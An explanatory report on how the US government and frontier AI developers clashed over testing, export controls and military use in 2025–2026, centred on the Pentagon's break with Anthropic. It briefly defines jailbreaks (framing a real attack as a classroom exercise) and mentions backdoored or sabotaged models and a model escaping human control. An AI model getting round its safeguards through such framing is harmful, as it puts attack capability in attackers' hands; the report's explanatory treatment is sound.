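# The US government and frontier AI companies, 2025 to 2026: national security, software security and the economy

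## The agencies, the companies and the powers involved

During 2025 and 2026, the United States government and the companies that build the most capable AI models argued over who should test those models, who could use them, and on what terms the military could buy them. The second Trump administration took office in January 2025 and began by removing federal safety rules for AI. By the end of 2026 it had blacklisted one developer from defense work, banned exports of that developer's models, helped choose another developer's customers, and signed a voluntary safety accord with the leaders of six companies. No federal statute in those two years required a developer to get approval before releasing a model. Officials relied on powers that Congress had written for other goods, and sometimes used no legal power at all.

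### Frontier models and software flaws

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time of its release. That level rises as the field advances, so a frontier model of 2024 was ordinary by 2026. Nearly all frontier models are large language models, which developers train on vast amounts of text and computer code and then train further to carry out tasks. A model that reads and writes code well enough for software firms to pay for it can also find mistakes in code, including those that let an intruder in, even if it was not built for hacking.

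Suppose an online shop shows each customer's invoice at a web address ending in the invoice number, such as 1001, but the programmer forgot to make the server check that the person requesting an invoice is the customer it belongs to. Anyone who changes 1001 to 1002 sees a stranger's name and address. The missing check is a flaw, or vulnerability. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw, in this case a ten-line script that counts upward from 1 and saves every invoice. A patch is a software change that removes the flaw, here a line that compares the invoice's owner with the logged-in customer. The same terms apply to flaws in browsers and operating systems, though those are much harder to see and an attacker may have to combine several of them.

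Defenders and attackers both start by reading the code to find a flaw, such as a missing check. The attacker's job is easier after that, because one exploit and one unpatched machine are enough. The defender has to write a patch, make sure it breaks nothing else, and get it onto every affected machine, which can take a hospital or a water utility months. Releasing the patch also helps attackers, who can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new.

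This is why early access became so important in 2026. If the people who maintain widely used software get a strong model some weeks before everyone else, they can find and fix flaws before attackers have the tool. "Trusted partners" are the organizations selected to receive a model before its general release. The difficulty is that somebody has to pick the partners and everybody else has to wait. Early access also doesn't reduce the number of vulnerability reports. By June 2026 CIO Dive was describing a "tidal wave" of reports generated by AI, and people still had to check each one and fix the real flaws.

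Developers try to keep attackers out by training models to refuse certain requests and adding filters. A jailbreak is an input that gets around those limits, for instance by presenting a real attack as a classroom exercise. Refusals are hard to apply in cybersecurity because defenders often need exploits too, to prove that a flaw is real, and their requests can be identical to an attacker's. One response is to limit who may use a model, and this drew the government into questions about customers.

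### The companies

Anthropic makes the Claude models, including Mythos, its strongest model at hacking, and Fable, a more restricted version for general release. Journalists usually call the company safety-focused because of its history. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, wanting to put more weight on the dangers of advanced AI. They set it up as a public benefit corporation, whose directors may balance profit against a stated public purpose. In 2023 the company published a policy that ties stronger safeguards to each rise in a model's dangerous abilities. The "safety-focused" label describes the company's aim but doesn't show how safe its models are, and Anthropic sells to the same customers as its rivals.

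OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds the Gemini models. Meta, which owns Facebook, has released many of its models with their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run them. No government or company can recall the weights once they are released. Microsoft sells other developers' models through its cloud service and builds some of its own. It also maintains Windows and Outlook, so it has a lot of old code to defend.

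Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, became part of his rocket company SpaceX as a unit called SpaceXAI. Nvidia designs the chips on which most of the other companies train their models, so it benefits when they grow. Jensen Huang ran Nvidia until the company announced his resignation in November 2026. Colette Kress, the finance chief, stepped in while the board looked for a successor, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*. The executives who met Trump in September 2026 included Musk, Huang, Dario Amodei, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*.

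### The federal bodies

The White House chief of staff can influence AI policy by deciding which officials and papers reach the president and by making departments work together, but has no statutory authority over AI companies. Susie Wiles played this role in AI policy for about eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*. Stephen Miller then took over. The White House announced his appointment on 6 November in *President Trump Names Stephen Miller as 33rd White House Chief of Staff* (2026).

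Two smaller White House offices supply the expertise. Michael Kratsios directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, or science office, which advises the president on technology. The National Cyber Director advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates digital policy across the government. Sean Cairncross held that job until November 2026, when Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, replaced him as acting director (Matishak 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). Cairncross and another of the people who had done most to coordinate policy during 2026 left within a month of each other.

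The Commerce Department administers export controls and houses the government's main point of contact for companies that want their models tested. That office is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and began as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, according to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, adjusted its priorities so that it would serve as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff run unclassified tests, under voluntary agreements, for risks such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons, but they cannot block a release. They also assess foreign models.

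CAISI is very small for its duties. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The administration hired and dismissed one director within days in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had recently begun to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying The Information, had already reported in October that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. The Associated Press also found that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, though it may not have stopped entirely, since NIST has listed an item on GLM-5.3,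 a Chinese model released in August 2026.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Pentagon that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, is responsible for classified testing. Its staff know how to break into systems, so they are well suited to judge a model's hacking ability. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order Trump signed on 2 June 2026, made the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", those with hacking abilities above a classified threshold. Commerce, acting through NIST, had only a consulting role in setting up that process.

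The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian networks and can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies. It mostly offers help to private operators, and the June order named rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as needing it. The Treasury Department looks after the security of the financial system, which hackers often target. Trump told it to form a clearinghouse with industry so that companies and agencies would not duplicate each other's searches for flaws and patches would go out in a sensible order.

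The Pentagon buys AI models for military work and can bar a supplier from that work. Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, uses the title Secretary of War, and official documents from September 2025 onward often call the Pentagon the Department of War.

### Four kinds of power

As a buyer, a government agency can insist on contract terms or buy from a competitor. The Pentagon can go further by designating a company a supply chain risk. This is a formal finding that the supplier endangers government systems, and it bars the supplier from some or all defense work. A company with enough other business can do without a federal contract, but a designation is harder to withstand because some of its other customers are defense contractors.

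Export control is the power that lets the government compel a developer that wants nothing from it. The Commerce Department may require a license before a company sends a controlled item or technology abroad, and in some cases before it shares the technology with a foreign national inside the United States. It can impose this requirement by public rule or by an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a license for a named item. Congress designed these controls for things like machine tools, chips and weapons components. They depend on where a technology goes and who receives it, so they are poorly suited to a model whose capabilities are a concern whoever uses it. The administration still used them on a model. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* listed, among the administration's approaches, "requiring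 Anthropic to suspend access" to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

Voluntary testing lets officials learn about a model before its public release. Under Trump's June order, the testing provisions cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a major developer may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, or the review may be too short to find a problem. Companies still had reasons to participate. The law firm Linklaters told clients that participants could help choose the trusted partners and would be better placed for government contracts. The prospect of contracts makes testing less voluntary for companies that want to sell to the government. Another law firm, Taft, thought in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that participation might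 become an industry norm.

Presidents of both parties have used public persuasion, which has no legal force. Under Joe Biden, leading developers made voluntary commitments on safe development and on sharing details with the government. In September 2026 Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing", but by early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor them. On 29 September he ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI", which is why CAISI was renamed. The order did not apply to private firms, but Musk said he would rename SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI, and Zuckerberg used the new term on an earnings call, as Hendrix (2026) recounted in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*. Their response suggests that the president has some influence over companies,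 but it is weak evidence that they would delay a profitable model at his request, since that would cost them far more than changing a word.

None of these powers amounts to a licensing requirement for releasing a model. Model developers had no equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, which drug companies must persuade that a medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it. In its July 2026 report, the Congressional Research Service still presented whether to require federal testing before release as a question for Congress, and it cited one bill that would mandate such evaluations for certain models.

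### The position in January 2025

The closest thing to a federal rule was Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It concerned "dual-use foundation models", powerful general models that could pose serious risks to security, and it listed automated hacking among those risks. Commerce had to require developers of these models to report on their training, who owned the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report as well, according to LegisTrack, which summarizes federal measures. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the requirement for developers applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold chosen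 to include only the largest training runs.

Linklaters describes these as testing and reporting requirements, but the binding part was the reporting. A developer had to disclose its test results but did not need permission to release a model, and bad results did not by themselves block a release. Biden based the requirements on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defense. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule for regular reporting, but it had not completed the rule when Biden left office.

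The AI Safety Institute also grew out of the 2023 order. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which Elizabeth Kelly, then its director, called "just the start". Under the agreements, described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would research how to measure dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements with its British counterpart.

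The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the U.S. AI Safety Institute were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The Congressional Research Service later noted that they did not provide for making test results public and did not cover other frontier developers. Three of those developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, joined only in 2026, under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The two original memoranda remained in place after Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

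## Deregulation, defense contracts and the first quarrels with Anthropic in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, when he signed the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). The new order canceled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, listing the one on AI between an order on vaccination rules for federal workers and another on sanctions in the West Bank. Its opening passage discusses diversity programs, the border and climate policy, but not AI. Developers no longer had any duty under Biden's order to report on their training runs and test results.

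Three days later, Trump set out his own policy in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which aimed "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave three advisers 180 days to write an action plan: his science adviser, his national security adviser, and his special adviser for AI and crypto, the venture capitalist David Sacks. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The order put no duties on AI companies. The Congressional Research Service later found that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble tasks in the Biden order he had revoked.

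Vice President JD Vance explained the reasoning at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, arguing that onerous rules would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and hold back a promising technology. The administration repeated his argument in its action plan, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, annotated in its own *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). On this view, a large company that asks for rules may be trying to protect itself from smaller competitors, and by October Sacks was accusing Anthropic of doing so.

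### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

The institute that tested models for the government survived the repeal but was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute had never had much power to limit them, and neither does CAISI. The law firm Steptoe noted that CAISI cannot issue regulations, though its evaluations could prompt other agencies to do so.

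Much of the work carried over, but Lutnick wanted the tests to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. That left less room for more speculative dangers, such as a model escaping human control. The Commerce Department told CAISI to help industry write voluntary standards, compare American AI with that of adversaries, check foreign systems for backdoors (hidden ways in), and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

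Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece listed by Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability and toward speed and competitiveness. A statement in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". CAISI's list of tasks still includes testing for hacking and weapons risks, which supports the more relaxed view in those areas. Carvao has the better case on the office's wider purpose, because CAISI no longer only measures risk but also lobbies against foreign rules.

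### Anthropic's proposals and the Action Plan

Anthropic had asked the administration to keep the institute. In a submission to the White House science office on 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) predicted that "powerful AI" could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027. The company used the term for systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. It wanted the government to be able to test any such system quickly, whether American or foreign.

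Anthropic gave two reasons for urgency. Its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had shown "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of biological weapons development, in the company's own tests and in voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes. Anthropic had also tested R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek distributed free online. R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the wording made the malicious purpose clear. Anthropic did not think R1 was a security threat, but a more capable model that also answered such questions could be one, and nobody could withdraw it once it was released.

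The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, and the text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). On security, the plan was closer to Anthropic's proposals than one might expect from the quarrels that autumn.

| Subject | Anthropic, March 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing office | Keep the AI Safety Institute and build on its agreements | CAISI leads tests in partnership with developers |
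| Compulsion | Require developers to test if evidence shows critical national-security risks | No requirement |
| Expertise and computing | A federal team with security and AI skills; classified computing for tests | Recruit leading AI researchers; expand classified computing |
| Sharing threats | Channels between AI companies and intelligence agencies | A center that shares AI threats across critical infrastructure |
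| Data centers | NIST security standards for the computers that train and run AI | Standards for high-security centers for military and intelligence use |
| Chip controls | Restrict Nvidia's H20 chip; lower the limit for unreviewed orders; fund enforcement | Track where chips are; control more parts of chipmaking machines; monitor end users |

The plan's case for testing was that American developers were ahead, so the dangers in their models were "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries would soon have. This suited an administration that disliked regulation. Testing an American model for its ability to help with hacking or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons became partly an intelligence exercise, and didn't imply that the developer needed permission for anything. The passage on open models left the decision of whether and how to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer",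 though within a year officials were helping to choose OpenAI's customers.

The administration expected better coding models to help both cyberattackers and defenders, and it worried about hospitals, utilities and similar operators with little money for security. It proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where operators could exchange warnings. Agencies were to share the flaws they knew about in AI systems through existing channels. The administration was optimistic that operators who adopted AI tools could stay ahead of attackers. Its plan did not include giving defenders a strong model before everyone else, which became the main idea in cyber defense in 2026.

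"Secure by design" means building protection into a system from the start. The plan applied the idea mostly to AI that the government itself uses. An attacker might, for example, corrupt a model's training data so that the model misreads one kind of image, and a military user might not notice in time. Under the plan, the Pentagon would keep refining its rules for responsible AI, the director of national intelligence would publish a standard for intelligence agencies, and CISA would add AI systems to its instructions for responding to cyberattacks. Since nobody can fully explain why a model gives a particular answer, the plan also included a research program on how models work and how to control them, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

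### The Pentagon contracts and the order against "woke AI"

Anthropic had already used its relationship with Amazon, one of its investors, to become the first AI company integrated into classified systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In June 2025 it announced Claude Gov, a version of its models for national security customers. It also reached military users through Palantir, a data-analysis company that does a lot of business with the Pentagon.

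On 14 July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a series of steps. The office wanted these for combat missions as well as for intelligence and office work. Anthropic's support for regulation evidently didn't disqualify it from receiving a contract.

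Nine days later Trump signed three orders alongside the Action Plan. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), they put some of the plan's recommendations into effect. One of them, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directed agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order applied only to federal purchases, so companies could still sell other models to other customers.

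The plan's matching passage was narrower than the slogan. It ruled out "top-down ideological bias", and Caleb Withers, one of the CNAS researchers, thought "top-down" was important. A model can pick up a political leaning from its training data without anyone choosing it, and a rule against top-down bias would cover only deliberate steering. Withers still didn't envy the officials who had to apply the rule. A model that advises on future weather has to draw on climate science, which some buyers might call ideological.

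The order was a possible threat to Anthropic's sales. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials close to Sacks had looked into whether Claude was "woke". Dario Amodei replied in October by citing a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which had found an earlier Claude model less biased than most competitors' main models. He also cited a Stanford study of how users perceived bias. The studies are reasonable evidence against singling out Claude, but they don't show that it was neutral, and Amodei accepted that no company's model is balanced in every reply.

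### State laws, chips, hiring and surveillance

The disagreement over state AI laws peaked that summer. Republicans had put a ten-year ban on such laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill, their main tax and spending measure. Sacks argued that a "patchwork" of state rules would slow American companies and help China. Anthropic lobbied against the ban, and in a June article in The New York Times Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument". He said he too preferred a single federal standard, but the bill would have blocked state laws without putting any federal rules in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

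The administration then tried to use federal funding to discourage state AI laws. In the Action Plan, it told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw this as an attempt to get a similar effect, and thought its strength would depend on how broadly officials read "AI-related". Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that it was the only major AI company to do so.

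The administration and Anthropic both said they wanted to keep America ahead of China, but they disagreed about chip exports. Anthropic wanted to restrict sales. The administration withdrew Biden's worldwide limits on chip exports and made large AI deals with Gulf states, on the theory that other countries should build on American technology. One of the July orders created a program for exporting complete packages of American AI. Selected packages could get federal loans, guarantees and insurance, according to *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, by the law firm Akin Gump.

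Anthropic opposed the Gulf agreement in May. The Commerce Department later let G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Amodei's sharpest criticism was of chip sales to China. He argued that filling Chinese data centers with chips China couldn't make was a greater danger to the American lead than one state law, and he named two Republican senators who agreed, Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley.

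Semafor reported in May 2025 that Trump officials also objected to Anthropic's hiring of three former Biden officials: Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the AI Safety Institute; Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council; and Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser. Sacks was still complaining about the hires in March 2026, when MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, quoted him as saying, "And guess where those Biden AI staffers went to work". Amodei defended the hiring, saying that every major AI company hires from both parties and that Anthropic had senior former Trump officials on an advisory council. The White House had other reasons to distrust Amodei, who before the 2024 election had urged associates to vote for Kamala Harris and compared Trump to a "feudal warlord".

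By September, Anthropic and the government were also in conflict over surveillance. Anthropic's usage policy restricted it, which hindered work for the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. This quarrel, which grew into the break with the Pentagon, was about what agencies could do with Claude, whereas the others were about what Anthropic said in public or wanted from lawmakers.

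### The October exchange

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, shared an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". According to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025), Clark thought too many people were pretending that AI could not threaten humanity. The Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee wrote in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025) that the essay described Clark as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading.

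Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

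Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser who helped write the Action Plan, joined in, accusing safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist and Democratic donor whose firm had invested in Anthropic, called it "one of the good guys". Sacks denied that he was targeting the company and pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use. He said Anthropic had chosen to present itself "as a foe of the Trump administration", a phrase also reported in Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025).

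Amodei (2025) replied on 21 October with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. It did not name Sacks, and 404 Media thought it was meant to calm investors. Amodei began by agreeing with Vance that the country should maximize AI's benefits and minimize its harms. He then listed Anthropic's work with the government: the Pentagon contract, Claude on classified networks and at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and an offer of Claude to every federal agency for $1. He wrote that Anthropic had praised the Action Plan and disagreed with one proposed amendment to Trump's bill. On startups, he pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

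Amodei described the points of agreement fairly but understated the disagreements. He repeated his objection to chip sales but left out the limits on surveillance, where Anthropic was refusing something the government wanted.

### Was it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture originally meant that an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Sacks used the term more loosely, to mean that a large company frightens lawmakers into passing rules that only large companies can afford to follow. This does happen. Gizmodo, in an article critical of Sacks, called capture "a real concern" in AI and noted that technology companies had lobbied state legislatures into passing privacy laws the industry approved of. The companies in that example gained from weak rules, so the companies that wanted no state AI laws at all deserve the same suspicion.

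Some of Anthropic's conduct fits the charge. It had published its own safety policy in 2023, so a law that made its large competitors publish theirs would require little extra work from it. The mandatory tests it suggested in March 2025 would also have been easier for a company that already worked with the government's testers. Stricter chip controls would slow its Chinese competitors. And Kelly, who ran the AI Safety Institute when it signed its agreement with Anthropic, later went to work for the company. Such moves make people suspect an agency of being too friendly with a company, although the institute had signed with OpenAI on the same day and regulated neither of them.

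However, SB 53 is a poor example of the harm Sacks described. The law covers Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $7 billion a year, but does not require a startup with $20 million in revenue to publish anything. A defender of Sacks could argue that startups will grow into the threshold, or that a mild first law makes a harsher one easier to pass, but these are arguments against state regulation in general and would apply even if Anthropic had kept quiet. One company also cannot take most of the blame for a political movement when 99 senators voted to let the states keep legislating.

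The charge of fear-mongering is harder to test, because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI over the dangers of AI before they had a product to protect. Anthropic also stopped selling to companies under Chinese control and, by Amodei's account, gave up significant revenue. This doesn't rule out self-interest, since a sincere belief can also be profitable. But a company trying to capture a regulator would normally try to get on with the people in charge, and Anthropic kept contradicting them in public.

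Sacks would have a stronger case if he had shown that Anthropic lobbied for a lower revenue threshold or for a license that only a few companies could get. Private messages in which its executives doubted their own warnings would be even stronger evidence. The posts that Axios, Bloomberg and Fortune quoted contain nothing like that. The facts support the milder criticism that Anthropic tends to ask for rules it already follows.

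### The December meetings

Anthropic kept working with Republicans where they agreed. On 2 December Chhabra, by then its head of national security, appeared before a Senate subcommittee chaired by the Republican Pete Ricketts. His prepared statement in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) addressed a goal that Anthropic shared with many in Trump's party. Later that month Amodei met Trump officials and several senators in Washington to try to improve relations. The argument over military use, which ended the Pentagon contract, began the following January.

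## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

The talks that broke down in February 2026 had begun the previous fall. The Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to AI models, and it told Anthropic to replace its own restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of the two lawsuits that followed, sets out the undisputed facts.

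### What the contract would have allowed

The Pentagon was asking for new terms, because Anthropic's policy for military users had always contained both exclusions. With those exclusions in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then the $200 million contract of July 2025. The policy was looser than the one for commercial customers, and allowed offensive hacking, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection.

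The weapons exclusion covered only systems in which Claude identifies a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the weapon without anyone approving the strike. An officer could still use Claude to draw up a list of targets and then order the attack. In June 2026 Bloomberg asked Amodei about a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International said had killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Amodei did not know whether the military had used Claude in the strike, but he said that such a use would not have violated Anthropic's restrictions.

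Amodei worried that existing law would permit too much surveillance. American agencies can buy some commercial data, such as location records from phones, without a warrant. An analyst might need days to follow one person through those records, while a model could follow everyone who attended a protest and match them with their purchases and online posts. Each step might be legal. In an email to the Pentagon, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". A contract that allows all lawful uses would allow such surveillance until Congress or the courts decided otherwise.

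Neither exclusion was enforced by technical means. Lin found that Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, and could not alter a model or switch it off once the Pentagon had installed it. If a military unit broke the terms, Anthropic might never find out. If Anthropic did find out, it could complain, sue or decline to supply the next model.

### The arguments on each side

The Pentagon mainly argued that Congress, the courts and elected leaders decide what the military may do, and that a supplier shouldn't add rules of its own. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have encouraged other suppliers to ask for exceptions too. Fox News reported that a Pentagon spokesman denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement.

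The Pentagon also had a practical argument, which was that people can disagree about what counts as "mass" surveillance or a "fully autonomous" weapon, and a commander can't wait in the middle of an operation for a company's lawyers to settle the question. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later testified that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If his account is accurate, it is the best evidence for the Pentagon's side.

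But the Pentagon didn't have to buy Claude. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon to another one. A supplier's refusal is a veto only if the buyer has no other supplier. The argument about authority is a good reason to end a contract, but it doesn't explain why a company that makes truck parts for the Army should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department, as Hegseth went on to demand.

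Anthropic's case on weapons rested on reliability. Amodei wrote on 15 January that the limits came from the company's understanding of "how these particular models behave", including how they fail, and not from a wish to second-guess military operations. Language models make mistakes that are hard to predict, and in a weapon a mistake could kill the wrong people. The Pentagon could answer that it tests models itself and has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. Anthropic slightly strengthened that answer when it argued in court that the Pentagon's tests were thorough enough to catch a sabotaged model. If so, the Pentagon should also be able to learn a good deal from its tests about whether Claude is fit for combat.

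The usual reply on surveillance is that Congress should change the outdated law, and that nobody elected Anthropic to do it. This is true, but a company can still decline to take part in surveillance while it waits for Congress to act. Anthropic's argument therefore justifies refusing to sell, though it gives the Pentagon no particular reason to sign.

The Pentagon and Anthropic found it hard to compromise because they disagreed about who should set the limits on military use. The Pentagon denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited, but it would not accept a limit written by a supplier, however unlikely it was to matter. Anthropic allowed nearly every other use, but would not rely on a standard that the government could change or reinterpret.

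### From Venezuela to the ultimatum

In February 2026 Axios reported that the military had used Claude in its intervention in Venezuela. Michael later said that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a company that supplies the Pentagon with software, and he cited this as a reason to distrust Anthropic. Lin did not name the operation in her order, and it was unclear to her whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or thought the operation wrong or illegal. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that Anthropic had no objection, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to interfere. The episode explains some of the Pentagon's irritation, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic obstructed the military.

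By then both sides were also arguing in public. In January Amodei had published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democracies, and he discussed the subject with The New York Times on 12 February. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

At a meeting with Anthropic on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the company's limits on its use. These threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude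 is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

Amodei refused the Pentagon's demands on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept them. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company on X of "arrogance and betrayal". He ordered the Pentagon to designate it a supply chain risk, and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

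Civilian agencies complied quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". That Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that if all the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue.

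### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The United States went to war with Iran shortly afterward, and one of the courts later gave the war great weight.

OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, the standard that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also reflected the principles of no domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. The contract tied these limits to existing law and Pentagon policy, so OpenAI's models could not direct an attack alone where law or policy required human control. That limit would loosen if the Pentagon relaxed its policy on autonomous weapons. Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons even where law and policy allowed them.

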